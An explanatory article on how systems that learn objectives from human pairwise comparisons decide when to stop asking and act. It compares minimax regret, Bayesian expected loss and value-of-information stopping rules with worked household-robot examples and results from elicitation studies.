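# When a system that learns its objective from human comparisons should stop asking and act: minimax regret, expected loss and satisficing

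## How a system learns an objective from comparisons, and why it must decide when to stop

Preference elicitation is the practice of asking a person questions to find out what they want, so that an adviser or a machine can choose on their behalf. It developed within decision analysis, which helps people with hard choices by writing down their options, the likely results and the value of each result. Roboticists and developers of language models now use versions of it to give artificial systems their objectives. Often the system shows a person two options at a time and asks which is better. Eventually it has to stop asking and act, while it still has only an approximate idea of what the person wants.

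The system has to learn a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Decision analysts call this a utility function. Few people can write theirs down, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) points out that hand-written ones often produce behaviour their designers did not intend. A common simplification describes each outcome by a few measurable features and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them. In one simulation from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. Four features matter, the arm's distance from a laptop, its distance from the person, its height above the table and how upright the cup stays, so learning the objective means learning four weights.

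An example with one unknown weight shows the problem. Suppose a household robot can clear the plates after dinner in three ways, each with a speed score and a safety score. Safety has a fixed weight of 1. Speed has a weight w between 0 and 1 that only the person knows, though perhaps not as a number.

| Method | Speed | Safety | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything in one trip, on a full tray | 20 | 0 | 20w |
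| B: one piece at a time | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C: several trips with half-full trays | 13 | 2 | 2 + 13w |

Someone in a hurry has a high w, and someone fond of the plates has a low one. A is best when w is above 0.3, and B is best when w is below 0.3. C is never best, but it comes close at w = 0.3, where it is worth 5.9 and A and B are each worth 6.

### What an answer does to the unknown weight

A comparison query is a question about which of two options a person prefers. The system need not be able to carry out either option. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for instance, use imagined outcomes, such as few critically ill patients under a long strict lockdown and more critically ill patients under looser rules. The robot could likewise describe two made-up methods, one with speed 10 and safety 0, the other with speed 0 and safety 5. The first is worth 10w and the second 5, so a person who prefers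 the first has a w of at least 0.5. If people never make mistakes, that one answer rules out half the range.

With more features, each answer places a linear constraint on the weights. If a person prefers the first option to the second, the weighted sum of the differences between the two options' features must be at least zero. With two weights, the possible values can be drawn as a square, and the constraint is a straight line across it that rules out everything on one side. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, collect these constraints for a robot learning how to move, and add a lower and an upper bound on each weight. The weights that satisfy all of them form the feasible set. More generally, the feasible set contains every reward function consistent with the answers so far and any prior bounds.

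Some questions rule out no weights. Once the robot knows that w is at least 0.5, asking whether A is better than B is useless, because the answer is the same for every remaining weight. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues test for this by computing the smallest and largest difference in value between two options over the feasible set, and they discard the question if both have the same sign.

A feasible set has no notion of one member being likelier than another, and a single careless answer can throw out the true weight for good. The usual alternative is to keep probabilities. The system starts from a prior, which says how likely each reward function is before any answers. After each answer it raises the probability of the reward functions that made the answer likely and lowers that of the others. The result is the posterior. To do this it needs a model of how people err, and the standard one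 is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If the options are worth r₁ and r₂ to the person, then

probability of choosing the first = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

When two methods are worth the same to a person, their choice between them is random, and the larger the difference in value, the more likely they are to pick the better one. Suppose the robot asks directly about A and B. A person with w = 0.5, for whom A is worth 10 and B is worth 6, picks A 98% of the time. At w = 0.35, A is worth 7 and B is still worth 6, and the person picks A 73% of the time. If every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the robot asks, B has a 30% chance of being the better method. If the person picks A, that chance falls to about 5%. A second answer for A, with an independent chance of error, would lower it to about 1.5%. If the person never made mistakes,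 the first answer would have lowered it to zero, and the robot could have stopped asking and fetched the tray.

The shape of the model is still an assumption, but it fits what Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) report from medical interviews in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. People's answers are most reliable far from the point where they are indifferent, and most error-prone close to it. Wilde and colleagues use a cruder assumption, in which the person answers correctly with a fixed probability however close the options are.

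### Why full knowledge seldom arrives, and is seldom needed

Even perfect answers leave some uncertainty about w. Each answer can at best halve the range of w, so ten answers leave an interval about a thousandth of the original width, and w is only one weight. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, tested their methods on a car-rental problem whose utility model has 150 parameters. Comparing every pair in a list of only 15 alternatives takes 105 questions.

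People tire long before that. Chajewska and colleagues, who worked on decisions about prenatal testing, report that people need training before they can answer at all, and that a significant share then contradict themselves. Different questioning techniques also give very different results for the same person. Clinicians had often given up on measuring each patient's utilities and used one "universal" utility function for everyone, which led to the advice that all women over 35 should have the test. But the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about the risk of miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

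More questions do not always fill the gaps, either. A person teaching the coffee robot may watch the laptop closely and pay little attention to how near the cup comes to their own body. Merker and colleagues therefore give their robot a prior that is concentrated for the laptop and flat for the person, and have it say which feature to look at when it asks. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models each answer as a measurement of the reward a person would endorse on reflection, filtered through what they happened to notice. If they never notice a feature, their answers carry no information about its weight, however many they give. *Lecture 8*, a set of slides on preference data for language models, adds that preferences drift during and after the questioning and depend on how the question is framed. It also describes circular preferences, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which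 no reward function can fit.

A good decision often needs only a fraction of this. After the answer that puts w at 0.5 or more, the robot's estimate of w is still very imprecise, but A is certain to be the best option. In general, as Wang and Boutilier explain in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, an option is provably optimal once the whole feasible set lies inside the region where that option is best. Such regions can be large. Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car and examined the driving each produced. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, because many different weights led to much the same driving.

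Chajewska and colleagues used the utility functions of 51 pregnant women and a model with 108 outcomes. Their program needed an average of between 2.3 and 9 questions, depending on the mother's age and how small a loss they required. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) applies the same reasoning. It separates finding the best alternative from ranking them all, since comparing clearly inferior alternatives does little to help with the choice.

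### Regret, and the two rules

To judge whether a decision is good enough, the system needs to measure its regret, also called loss, which is how much less it is worth than the best available option under the same reward function. Most authors calculate this by subtraction, but Wilde and colleagues divide one cost by the other. If w is 0.5, methods A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 8.5, so their regrets are 0, 4 and 1.5. If w is 0.1, they are worth 2, 6 and 3.3, so their regrets are 4, 0 and 2.7. Calculating regret requires numerical values, not just a ranking. Boutilier and colleagues observe that knowing one decision may be better than another does not tell the system whether the difference justifies another question.

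The robot cannot calculate its actual regret, because that depends on w, which it does not know. It can only calculate the regret for each w in the feasible set, or average it over the posterior. Suppose the person had instead answered the first question by preferring the slow made-up method. Then w would lie between 0 and 0.5, with B best over part of that range and A over the rest. The robot would have to decide whether to ask again and, if the person had left the room, which method to use.

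These are separate questions and call for separate rules. A stopping rule says when to stop asking. An acting rule says which option to take then. (How to pick the next question is a third matter, and a system can settle it independently of both.) Stopping rules in particular vary a good deal:

- *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a procedure that stops when the feasible set has shrunk to a prescribed size.
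- Boutilier and colleagues stop when the worst regret that their recommended option could have drops below a tolerance, an amount of regret chosen in advance.
- Chajewska and colleagues do the same with the average regret over the posterior.
- Wang and Boutilier also allow for weighing the cost of a question against the improvement it is likely to bring.

The width of the interval alone is not enough to decide whether the robot should keep asking. The same option is best everywhere between 0.5 and 1, so no answer can change the robot's choice, but a rule based only on width would keep asking because the interval is wide. The much narrower interval from 0.29 to 0.31 leaves the choice between A and B open, yet the robot loses at most 0.2 whichever it picks. Rules based on regret avoid asking questions that can't change the choice. They differ over whether to guard against the worst case or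 the average one.

A designer can mix the two kinds of rule. Wang and Boutilier's system may stop because further questions are too burdensome, then act by minimax regret, taking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Boutilier and colleagues suggest using probabilities to choose the questions and regret, which needs no probabilities, to make the decision. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek separate stopping from question selection, so the same questioning method can run until it uses up a fixed budget of comparisons or until the probability of losing more than, say, 5% is low enough. In their simulations, the probability rule saved between 11% and 36% of the comparisons the budget allowed after the opening set.

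### The fixed budget in language model training

Language models usually learn from comparisons without a stopping rule of this kind. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, typically with the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The result is a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation the system may meet. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that the score is a proxy estimated from finite data, which training treats as the real objective. They also stress that with enough training, the score can keep rising while actual quality falls.

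Budgets and contracts normally determine how many comparisons are collected. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical purchase, in which the data arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks and a smaller contract costs around $500,000. A team whose training is not yet working in the final weeks has to keep collecting anyway. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a human comparison at about $1.30, so $1,000 buys 769 of them. The paper compares kinds of data by how good a model each produces for a given budget, and takes that budget as an input. Even when an algorithm chooses each question carefully, as in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), it may keep asking until it reaches a preset number of queries.

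A team can buy more data if the model performs poorly, but judging the model's performance is different from working out whether another comparison could change what the system does, and by how much. The usual rule for acting is to treat the fitted reward model as true and train the policy to score as highly on it as possible, often with a limit on how far the policy may move from where it started.

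## Minimax regret: limit the worst possible loss

A system that uses minimax regret considers all the reward functions that fit the person's answers about equally well (the feasible set), instead of treating its fitted reward function as true. For each option, it calculates the most it could lose, compared with choosing the best option, under any reward function in that set. It keeps asking questions until some option's worst loss is small enough to accept, then takes the option whose worst loss is smallest.

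The statistician Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret for decisions in which the decision maker does not know the state of the world and has no probabilities for it. Boutilier and colleagues apply it to a system that does not know what its user wants. Regret here means the loss that the system's ignorance could cause, not a feeling. They argue that any system that chooses for other people has some ignorance of this kind, and that its designer often knows little more than bounds on each weight. Sensible probabilities over the preferences of a wide class of users are much harder to obtain. Minimax regret needs only the bounds, and it still gives the user a guarantee about the worst possible loss.

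A more familiar cautious rule, maximin, takes the option whose worst possible value is highest. Boutilier (2009), in *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, contrasts the two rules with three decisions and three utility functions that the user might have:

| | Decision D1 | Decision D2 | Decision D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value under u₁ | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Value under u₂ | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Value under u₃ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
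| Worst value | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Max regret | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Maximin picks D3, which gains one point over D2 if the user has u₃ but gives up five points if the user has u₁ or u₂. Minimax regret picks D2, which is never more than one point below the best.

The dinner robot faces a similar choice before it has asked anything. The worst values of A, B and C are 0, 6 and 2, so maximin picks B (carrying the plates one at a time), even though a person in a great hurry would lose 14 by that choice. Maximin is also a poor way to decide whether to ask a question. B is worth 6 whatever w is, and no method is worth more than 6 if w is 0. Since w might be 0, no question is certain to raise the value that the robot can guarantee. A maximin robot that judged each question by its worst answer would never ask anything, although one well-chosen question is enough to find the best method.

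### Definitions and the guarantee

Let W be the feasible set, and let V(x, w) be the value of option x to a person with weights w. The definition has three stages. The pairwise regret of x against another option y is the most that the system could lose by choosing x when it could have had y:

R(x, y) = the maximum, over all w in W, of V(y, w) − V(x, w).

The max regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any available option:

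MR(x) = the maximum, over all y, of R(x, y).

The minimax regret of the feasible set is the smallest max regret on offer:

MMR(W) = the minimum, over all x, of MR(x).

Boutilier and colleagues describe this as a game against an adversary. The system chooses x, and then the adversary chooses the person's weights and a rival option y so as to make x look as bad as possible. For the robot, with w anywhere between 0 and 1, the pairwise regrets are:

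| Method chosen | Against A | Against B | Against C | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 14 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

A's regret is largest when w is 0, where B is worth 6 and A is worth nothing. B and C have their largest regret when w is 1. The rule picks C, the half-full trays, because its maximum regret is 5 and every other method can fall further below the best. A fully informed adviser would never recommend C, since it is never the best method.

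Two facts make the number useful. The first is that the chosen option can't fall short of the best by more than the minimax regret. Call the chosen option x\* and the person's true weights w₀, and suppose that w₀ is in W. R(x\*, y) is the largest value that V(y, w) − V(x\*, w) takes anywhere in W, and w₀ is one of the places where it could take it. So for every option y,

V(y, w₀) − V(x\*, w₀) ≤ R(x\*, y) ≤ MR(x\*) = MMR(W).

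An average cannot exceed a maximum, so the same number also bounds the option's expected loss, whatever probabilities one assigns to the members of W.

The second fact is that a new answer cannot raise the bound. An answer shrinks W to a subset W′. The maximum over part of a set is never larger than the maximum over the whole, so no option's max regret goes up, and neither does the smallest max regret. The first fact depends on truthful answers, because once a false answer has removed w₀, the system keeps computing a bound that no longer applies to this person.

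The actual loss can rise even as the bound falls. Suppose w is really 0.44, which makes A worth 8.8. At first the robot would pick C and lose 1.08. It then asks whether w is above 0.45, and the person truthfully says no. The bound drops from 5 to 3, but the robot now picks B, which achieves the new bound, and loses 2.8.

A robot that can choose at random can lower the bound on its regret without asking anything. If it picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the average value of its choice is 14w + 1.8. That is 4.2 below the best method when w is 0 or 1, and the gap is smaller in between. No other mixture of the three methods does better, and including C makes the bound slightly worse. But the 4.2 is an average over the robot's random choice. If w is 1 and the robot happens to pick B, the person still loses 14 that evening, so C, with its bound of 5, is better for someone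 who wants a limit on each single decision.

### How a computer finds the bound

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, V(y, w) − V(x, w) is a weighted sum too, and each answer is a linear constraint on the weights. Finding the pairwise regret is therefore a linear program, the problem of making a weighted sum as large as possible within linear constraints. Write f(x) for the list of x's feature scores and w·f(x) for their weighted sum. To find R(x, y), the computer has to

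maximise w·(f(y) − f(x)),
subject to w·(f(p) − f(q)) ≥ 0 for every answer in which the person preferred p to q,
and to the lower and upper bound on each weight.

Standard software solves such problems quickly. Wang and Boutilier run one program for each ordered pair of options, take the largest result for each option, and pick the option whose largest result is smallest. This takes six programs for three options and 702 for 27.

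When there are few weights, it is practical to find an option's largest regret by checking every corner of the feasible set. The option's regret at a given w is the largest of several linear functions of w, and such a function always reaches its maximum at a corner. The robot's feasible set has two corners, 0 and 1, so every entry in its table comes from one of them. Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields, in *Eliciting Bid Taker Non-price Preferences in (Combinatorial) Auctions*, use the corners to help a company choose among suppliers' bids. With six unknown weights, they start from 64 corners. Each answer removes some corners and creates an average of 54 new ones, and the computer finds the best set of bids at each new corner. In their tests, a full update took less than 11 seconds.

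Comparing every pair of products is impractical when a customer can combine features freely. In the car-rental problem of Boutilier and colleagues, 26 attributes such as size, manufacturer and safety equipment give about 62 billion possible combinations. One way to make this manageable is to write the value of a car as a sum of parts, each of which depends on only a few attributes. A part can still capture interactions between attributes. In a similar model of house buying, for example, a large garden may matter less if there is a park nearby. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) work out what questions about such parts must mean for the answers to be combined consistently, and propose several new kinds of question.

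The second device is to start the adversary with a short list of rival options and lengthen it only when necessary. Suppose the list contains only B. The robot's best choice is then B itself, with a regret of 0. The computer next searches for the largest loss an unrestricted adversary could cause if the robot chose B, finds a loss of 14 from A at w = 1, and adds A to the list. Against A and B together, the best choice is C, with a regret of 5. Even an unrestricted adversary can't cause a loss greater than 5 if the robot chooses C, so the search ends.

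At every stage, the regret against the short list is a lower bound on the true minimax regret, and the full max regret of the current choice is an upper bound. The computer can therefore stop early and still report a valid bound. Boutilier and colleagues needed 63 of the 62 billion rivals and 15 seconds for the car-rental problem, and seven of 48 million rivals and half a second for the houses.

### When to stop, and what to ask

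The system recomputes the minimax regret after each answer and stops asking once the regret is below the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1, the robot cannot act at first, because its initial bound is 5. If it asks "A or B?", either answer shows which side of 0.3 the weight lies on, and so which method is best. The bound then falls to 0, and the robot can act.

If the robot had asked a less useful question and learned only that w lies between 0 and 0.5, the max regrets would be 6 for A and 4 for both B and C. It would have to ask again or, if it could not, pick B or C, either of which guarantees a regret of at most 4. This work has produced several strategies for choosing questions, and they differ greatly in how fast they lower the bound.

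*Halve largest gap* asks about whichever unknown number has the widest range, and cuts that range in half. Suppose there are n unknown numbers, each with a lower and an upper bound, and let m be the sum, over the parts of the utility function, of the widest range in each part. No option's value can then be uncertain by more than m. The option with the highest possible value therefore has a max regret of at most m, because no rival can exceed that value and the option itself can fall short of it by at most m. Every n questions cut the widest range at least in half, so n × log₂(m/ε) questions are enough to bring the minimax regret down to any target ε. For some problems no strategy can do better, but the number of questions can be large. With 150 unknown numbers, the bound for reducing m to a sixteenth is 600 questions.

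On most problems the strategy wastes questions, because it doesn't take into account which options are available or which of them could still be best. In the robot's case, the robot asks whether w is above 0.5. If the answer is yes, it can stop asking. If the answer is no, the bound stays at 4, and the robot may need three questions to get it below 1.

In the simplest form of the *current solution* strategy, the system asks the person to compare the option it would choose now with the rival that the adversary would pick to maximize the regret of that choice. These two options determine the bound. If the person prefers the system's choice, the adversary's reward function drops out of the feasible set. If the person prefers the rival, the bound may not fall at once, but the answer usually removes a good part of the set.

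For the robot, the two options are C and A. A person who prefers A has a w of at least 2/7, and the robot can pick A with a bound of 0.29. A person who prefers C has a w of at most 2/7, and the robot should then pick B, because anyone who cares so little about speed that they prefer C to A is better off with B than with C.

Wang and Boutilier compare strategies that look one question ahead. Their questions are standard gambles, in which the person chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst outcome otherwise. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, a person who takes the guaranteed outcome values it above l. For each possible question, the computer can calculate the minimax regret that would follow each answer.

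*Maximin improvement* asks the question whose less helpful answer lowers the bound the most, and stops when no question is certain to lower it by more than a small threshold. It often stops while the bound is still high, even though it seems a natural fit for a worst-case rule. A small example shows why.

Suppose the robot has to choose one of three unfamiliar pieces of music to play during dinner, and knows only that the person would rate each of them somewhere between 0 and 1. Whichever piece it picks could be worth 0 while another is worth 1, so the bound is 1. If it asks whether the first piece rates above some level l, a yes would lower the bound to 1 − l, but a no would leave the other two pieces as uncertain as before and the bound at 1. Asking the person to compare two of the pieces has the same weakness, since the winner might be worth 0 and the third piece 1. Every question has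 a possible answer that leaves the bound at 1, so the strategy stops before asking anything.

Yet two questions are certain to halve the bound. The robot asks whether the first piece rates above 0.5 and, if not, whether the second does. If either answer is yes, it plays that piece, and if both are no, it plays the third. In each case, no other piece can be more than 0.5 better. The first no seemed worthless only because the strategy did not look beyond it. The robot therefore should not stop just because no single question guarantees progress. The worst loss may still be as large as possible, and a short series of questions may be guaranteed to reduce it substantially.

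Averaging the improvement from the two answers seems an obvious remedy, but it fails in another way. In the music example a yes lowers the bound by l and a no by nothing, so the average is l/2, which is highest when l is 1. The robot would ask whether the piece rates above 1, receive the inevitable no, learn nothing and ask again. *Expected improvement* corrects this by weighting each answer by its probability:

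expected improvement = MMR now − [P(yes) × MMR after yes + P(no) × MMR after no].

If every rating is equally likely, the chance of a yes is 1 − l, the expected improvement is l(1 − l), and the best question uses l = 0.5. Wang and Boutilier prove that as long as the minimax regret is above zero, some question has a positive expected improvement, and at least one answer to the best question lowers the bound.

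The formula uses probabilities, which minimax regret was meant to avoid, but they affect only which questions the system asks. If the probabilities are wrong, the system may ask more questions than necessary, but the bound it reports remains valid because it depends only on the constraints.

### How fast the bound falls in practice

Wang and Boutilier tested the strategies on a program that bids in three auctions at once. It can bid low, medium or high in each, which gives 27 possible decisions. It may end up with any of eight sets of goods, whose values to the user are unknown. They drew 40 random users, with utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and simulated their answers.

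Maximin improvement stalled within five questions in every run. At that point the bound on regret averaged 0.8, and the true regret, which only the experimenters could see, averaged 0.3. A user would have received a poor decision with almost no guarantee of its quality. Average improvement had lowered the bound only to 0.18 after 40 questions. Expected improvement brought the bound below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40, and its true regret was below 0.1 after five.

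Under this stopping rule, a program with a tolerance of 0.1 would have asked about 15 more questions than it needed, 20 instead of five, because it could not detect that its decisions were already good enough on average.

Regret can fall quickly even when the probabilities used to choose questions are wrong. In a test on flights from Toronto to San Francisco, Wang and Boutilier drew users whose preferences clustered tightly around typical values. When the program had a rough approximation of that clustering, its true regret fell to zero within four questions in every run. When it wrongly treated all utility functions as equally likely, the bound and the true regret still fell very quickly.

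Boutilier and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. In the car-rental problem, the initial bounds on users' preferences left a minimax regret of about 18% of the value of the best car. The *current solution* strategy reduced that to less than 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160, averaged over 45 simulated users. In the house-buying problem, it reduced minimax regret from 40% to less than 5% in about 120 questions. Halving the largest gap did much worse in the car-rental problem because many of its questions were about combinations that nobody could rent.

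Exact calculation took 83 seconds per question on the car-rental problem. When Boutilier and colleagues stopped the calculation after five seconds, the resulting questions were practically as good. A simpler strategy, which asks about the option with the highest possible value and the option with the highest guaranteed value, did almost as well in a tenth of a second.

Eighty questions are far too many for someone who wants a car for the weekend. Boutilier and colleagues chose the problem partly to test the limits of computation, and they suggest that even 160 questions would be reasonable when the stakes are high. Their simulated users answered every question correctly and had preferences within the initial bounds. The experiments therefore show how fast the bound on regret falls when these assumptions hold, but not how often they hold for real people.

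Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) tested the method with 40 people in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*. UTPref helps students find rented accommodation. It keeps an incomplete model of each student's preferences and recommends homes by minimax regret. The researchers examined how close the system could bring people to the best available home, and whether people understood and accepted the criterion.

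A year earlier, Boutilier had summarised a user study with Braziunas, probably the same one. He reported that people found minimax regret comprehensible and reasonably intuitive, though they took to some types of question more readily than others. They reached nearly optimal choices with much less time and effort than they needed to search a small database themselves, and they were very satisfied with the process. Boutilier also concluded that simple additive models of preference are unrealistic, but that the task doesn't require the full set of methods for questioning people about more complicated ones. These findings help show whether people will accept the method, but they don't test its guarantee, because nobody has independent access to a student's true utility function.

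### The charge of pessimism

Minimax regret has long been criticised as too cautious, and Savage could not give it what Boutilier and colleagues call a "categorical" defence. In the Bayesian view, a decision maker should put probabilities on whatever it is unsure about and choose by the average, and should not let the choice depend on a barely credible reward function. The dinner robot is open to this criticism because it picks C based on the two ends of the range. It would do so even if nearly everybody had a w close to 0.5, where A is better by 1.5. Adding an option that the robot would never pick can also change its choice.

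Boutilier and colleagues have two replies. The practical one is that probabilities over something as complicated as a utility function are hard to construct and compute with, and the necessary approximations remove much of the theoretical advantage of using them. They accept that Bayesian methods may be entirely appropriate where good probabilities exist.

The other reply is that pessimism matters little if the system can ask questions. The system can use minimax regret to choose questions as well as options, and relatively few questions often reduce the regret to a very low level, sometimes to zero. At zero, the chosen option is the best one for every reward function left in the feasible set, so it is optimal under both a cautious rule and a bold one. This reply works as long as the person is willing to continue, but it does not help a system that has to act while the bound is still high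 because the person has left or the questions have run out. The option the system picks then depends entirely on the extremes of the feasible set.

Some people want the caution anyway. In procurement, a company inviting bids has to weigh price against other things, such as the number of suppliers and how often they deliver on time. Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields found that buyers would give loose bounds on these trade-offs but would not commit to exact weights. One reason was that the buyer often represents several people who disagree: the finance director wants low costs, the marketing department wants punctual deliveries, and the plant managers want few suppliers.

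Clients of automated systems in this field had objected to recommendations that were only good on average. They did not want to "leave money on the table", even if the odds of doing so were low, and asked for a guarantee that further questions could save them no more than a limited amount. Minimax regret provides that limit at every stage. The finance director and the plant managers can also use it to decide when to stop arguing over the weights. Once the max regret is small, no compromise within the bounds they have already accepted could improve the result by more than that amount.

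## Expected loss: stop when another question is not worth its cost

A company that fears missing out on profit wants to know the most it could lose. The Bayesian approach suits someone who cares more about the average loss, perhaps because they make many such decisions or have good records of what earlier customers wanted. The system keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions and chooses the option with the highest average value. It asks another question only if the answer would, on average, improve its choice by more than the question costs.

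Calculating expected loss requires a prior over users' preferences, and in some fields one is easy to get. Chajewska and colleagues point out that many medical centres collect large databases of patients' utility functions to help judge new treatments. A system can use these databases to estimate how preferences vary in the population, then start from that estimate with each new patient. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes how recommender systems can do the same with the behaviour of earlier users.

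### What a question is worth

The expected loss of an option x is its regret averaged over the posterior. Writing E for that average,

EL(x) = E[the maximum, over all y, of V(y, w)] − E[V(x, w)].

The first term is the average value a system would get if it knew w. It is the same for every option, so the option with the lowest expected loss is the one with the highest average value.

Suppose the dinner robot considers every w between 0 and 1 equally likely. If it knew w, it would pick B when w is below 0.3 and A when w is above 0.3, and get 10.9 on average.

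| Method | Average value | Expected loss | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one trip, full tray | 10 | 0.9 | 6 |
| B: one piece at a time | 6 | 4.9 | 14 |
| C: half-full trays | 8.5 | 2.4 | 5 |

The robot therefore picks A, where minimax regret would pick C. A has a 30% chance of being the wrong choice, and the average loss in those cases is 3, so its expected loss is 0.9. If the tolerance on expected loss is 1, the robot fetches the tray without asking anything, even though a person with a w of 0 would lose 6.

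Each method's value is a linear function of w, so its average value depends only on the average w. The robot could replace its posterior with the mean, 0.5, and make the same choice. Chajewska and colleagues use this shortcut when they give each medical outcome its mean utility and solve the decision problem as if those utilities were known. A Bayesian system can therefore act just like one that takes a single fitted reward function as true. The spread of the posterior matters when the system decides whether to ask a question before acting.

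The value of information of a question q is the average improvement that its answer brings to the final choice:

VOI(q) = [the sum, over all answers r, of P(r) × the best average value after r] − the best average value now.

If the robot asks "A or B?" and gets a truthful answer, it will do B when w is below 0.3 and A otherwise. This raises its average value from 10 to 10.9, so the question is worth 0.9. Asking whether w is above 0.5 is worth only 0.5. If the answer is yes, the robot does A, which then averages 15. If the answer is no, it does B, which averages 6, compared with 5 for A and 5.25 for C. The overall average is therefore 10.5. If people err as the Bradley-Terry model describes, "A or B?" is still worth about 0.82, because most wrong answers come when the two methods are worth nearly the same.

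The expected loss of the best option, here A, is the gap between what the robot would get on average if it knew w and what it gets on average by choosing now. This gap is also called the value of perfect information. No number of answers can improve the choice more than knowing w would, so the gap caps what further questioning can gain. "A or B?" reaches that cap in one step, which is why its value equals A's expected loss of 0.9. If every question costs more than 0.9, the robot can stop without working out the value of any of them.

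### The least favourable prior

The figure of 0.9 depends on the uniform prior. Suppose instead that w is 0 with probability 70% and 1 with probability 30%. A and B then both have an average value of 6, C has 5.9, and a robot that knew w would average 10.2. The smallest expected loss is now 4.2, which equals the minimax regret of the robot that chooses at random between A and B.

Under any prior, the best option's expected loss is at most that of the random mixture, and the mixture's expected loss is at most its largest regret, 4.2. The two numbers agree because this prior raises the smallest expected loss to that limit. Statisticians call it the least favourable prior. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees such a match for any finite set of options and reward functions. In the game between the system and its adversary, the least favourable prior is the adversary's best strategy if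 both sides may randomise.

Randomised minimax regret is therefore a Bayesian rule with one particular prior. In the robot's case, that prior puts all the probability on the two extreme weights and none on the moderate weights that most people may have, so a critic can fairly doubt that anyone believes it. But the figure of 4.2 is useful even without a prior, because perfect knowledge of w is worth at most that much on average, whatever the right probabilities are. A robot whose questions all cost more than 4.2 should therefore stop asking.

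No prior can justify C, because a robot that picks A with probability 0.65 and B otherwise gets 13w + 2.1 on average, which is 0.1 more than C for every w. Minimax regret without randomisation still selects C, which avoids the evenings when the random choice turns out badly. A Bayesian who cares only about average value has no reason to give up 0.1 on average to avoid those evenings.

### A tolerance or a price

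Chajewska and colleagues stop when the expected loss falls below a fixed tolerance. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, instead gives each question a cost and weighs it against the expected gain from the answer. The first rule can stop earlier or later than the second. With a tolerance of 1, the robot doesn't ask "A or B?", even if the answer would gain 0.9 and the question would cost the person only 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.5, it asks for the same gain of 0.9 even when that means interrupting a phone call, at a cost of perhaps 2.

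A robot that asks questions until its expected loss falls below a tolerance may also never stop if the person can't help. If they have never noticed a feature, their answers contain no information about its weight, so further questions may not reduce the expected loss enough. A rule that compares each question's value with its cost stops at once, because these questions have zero value.

The value of an answer also depends on how often the system will use it. If the robot clears the table every evening and w stays the same, an answer worth 0.9 tonight is worth 90 over a hundred evenings, while the person answers only once. A designer who counts only the first evening will make the robot ask too little. The losses from A will average close to the predicted loss across a hundred households with different weights, but not over a hundred evenings in one household, where a person with a w of 0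 will lose 6 every evening.

A question's cost is hard to set because it must be in the same units as the reward. If the reward scores how well plates are cleared, few people could say how many points ten seconds of their attention is worth. To set a tolerance, they only have to judge how much loss is acceptable. Some questions also cost more than others. Chajewska and colleagues note that questions near a person's point of indifference are harder, and that a second question in a row about the same outcome is easier than one that returns to an outcome from several questions earlier. They suggest adding these costs to the calculation.

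### The prenatal-testing experiment

The experiment by Chajewska and colleagues shows how a tolerance on expected loss works with real preferences. The program had to recommend which prenatal test to have, if any, and whether to end the pregnancy after each possible result. One of the two tests is more accurate and available earlier, but carries a higher risk of miscarriage. The experiment used 51 utility functions from an earlier study of pregnant women. The researchers divided these functions into five groups and tested the program on each group, using a prior estimated from the other four.

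The program always asked the standard-gamble question with the highest value of information. The probability in each gamble could take infinitely many values, but Chajewska and colleagues proved that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the best probability always lies at a point where two strategies are equally good, which leaves a short list to check. To estimate the expected loss, the program drew utility functions at random from the posterior, found the best strategy for each, and averaged how much worse its current recommendation would be than that strategy.

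They tried two tolerances. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, with ranges that cover mothers of different ages, the results were:

| | Looser tolerance | Tighter tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Worst loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

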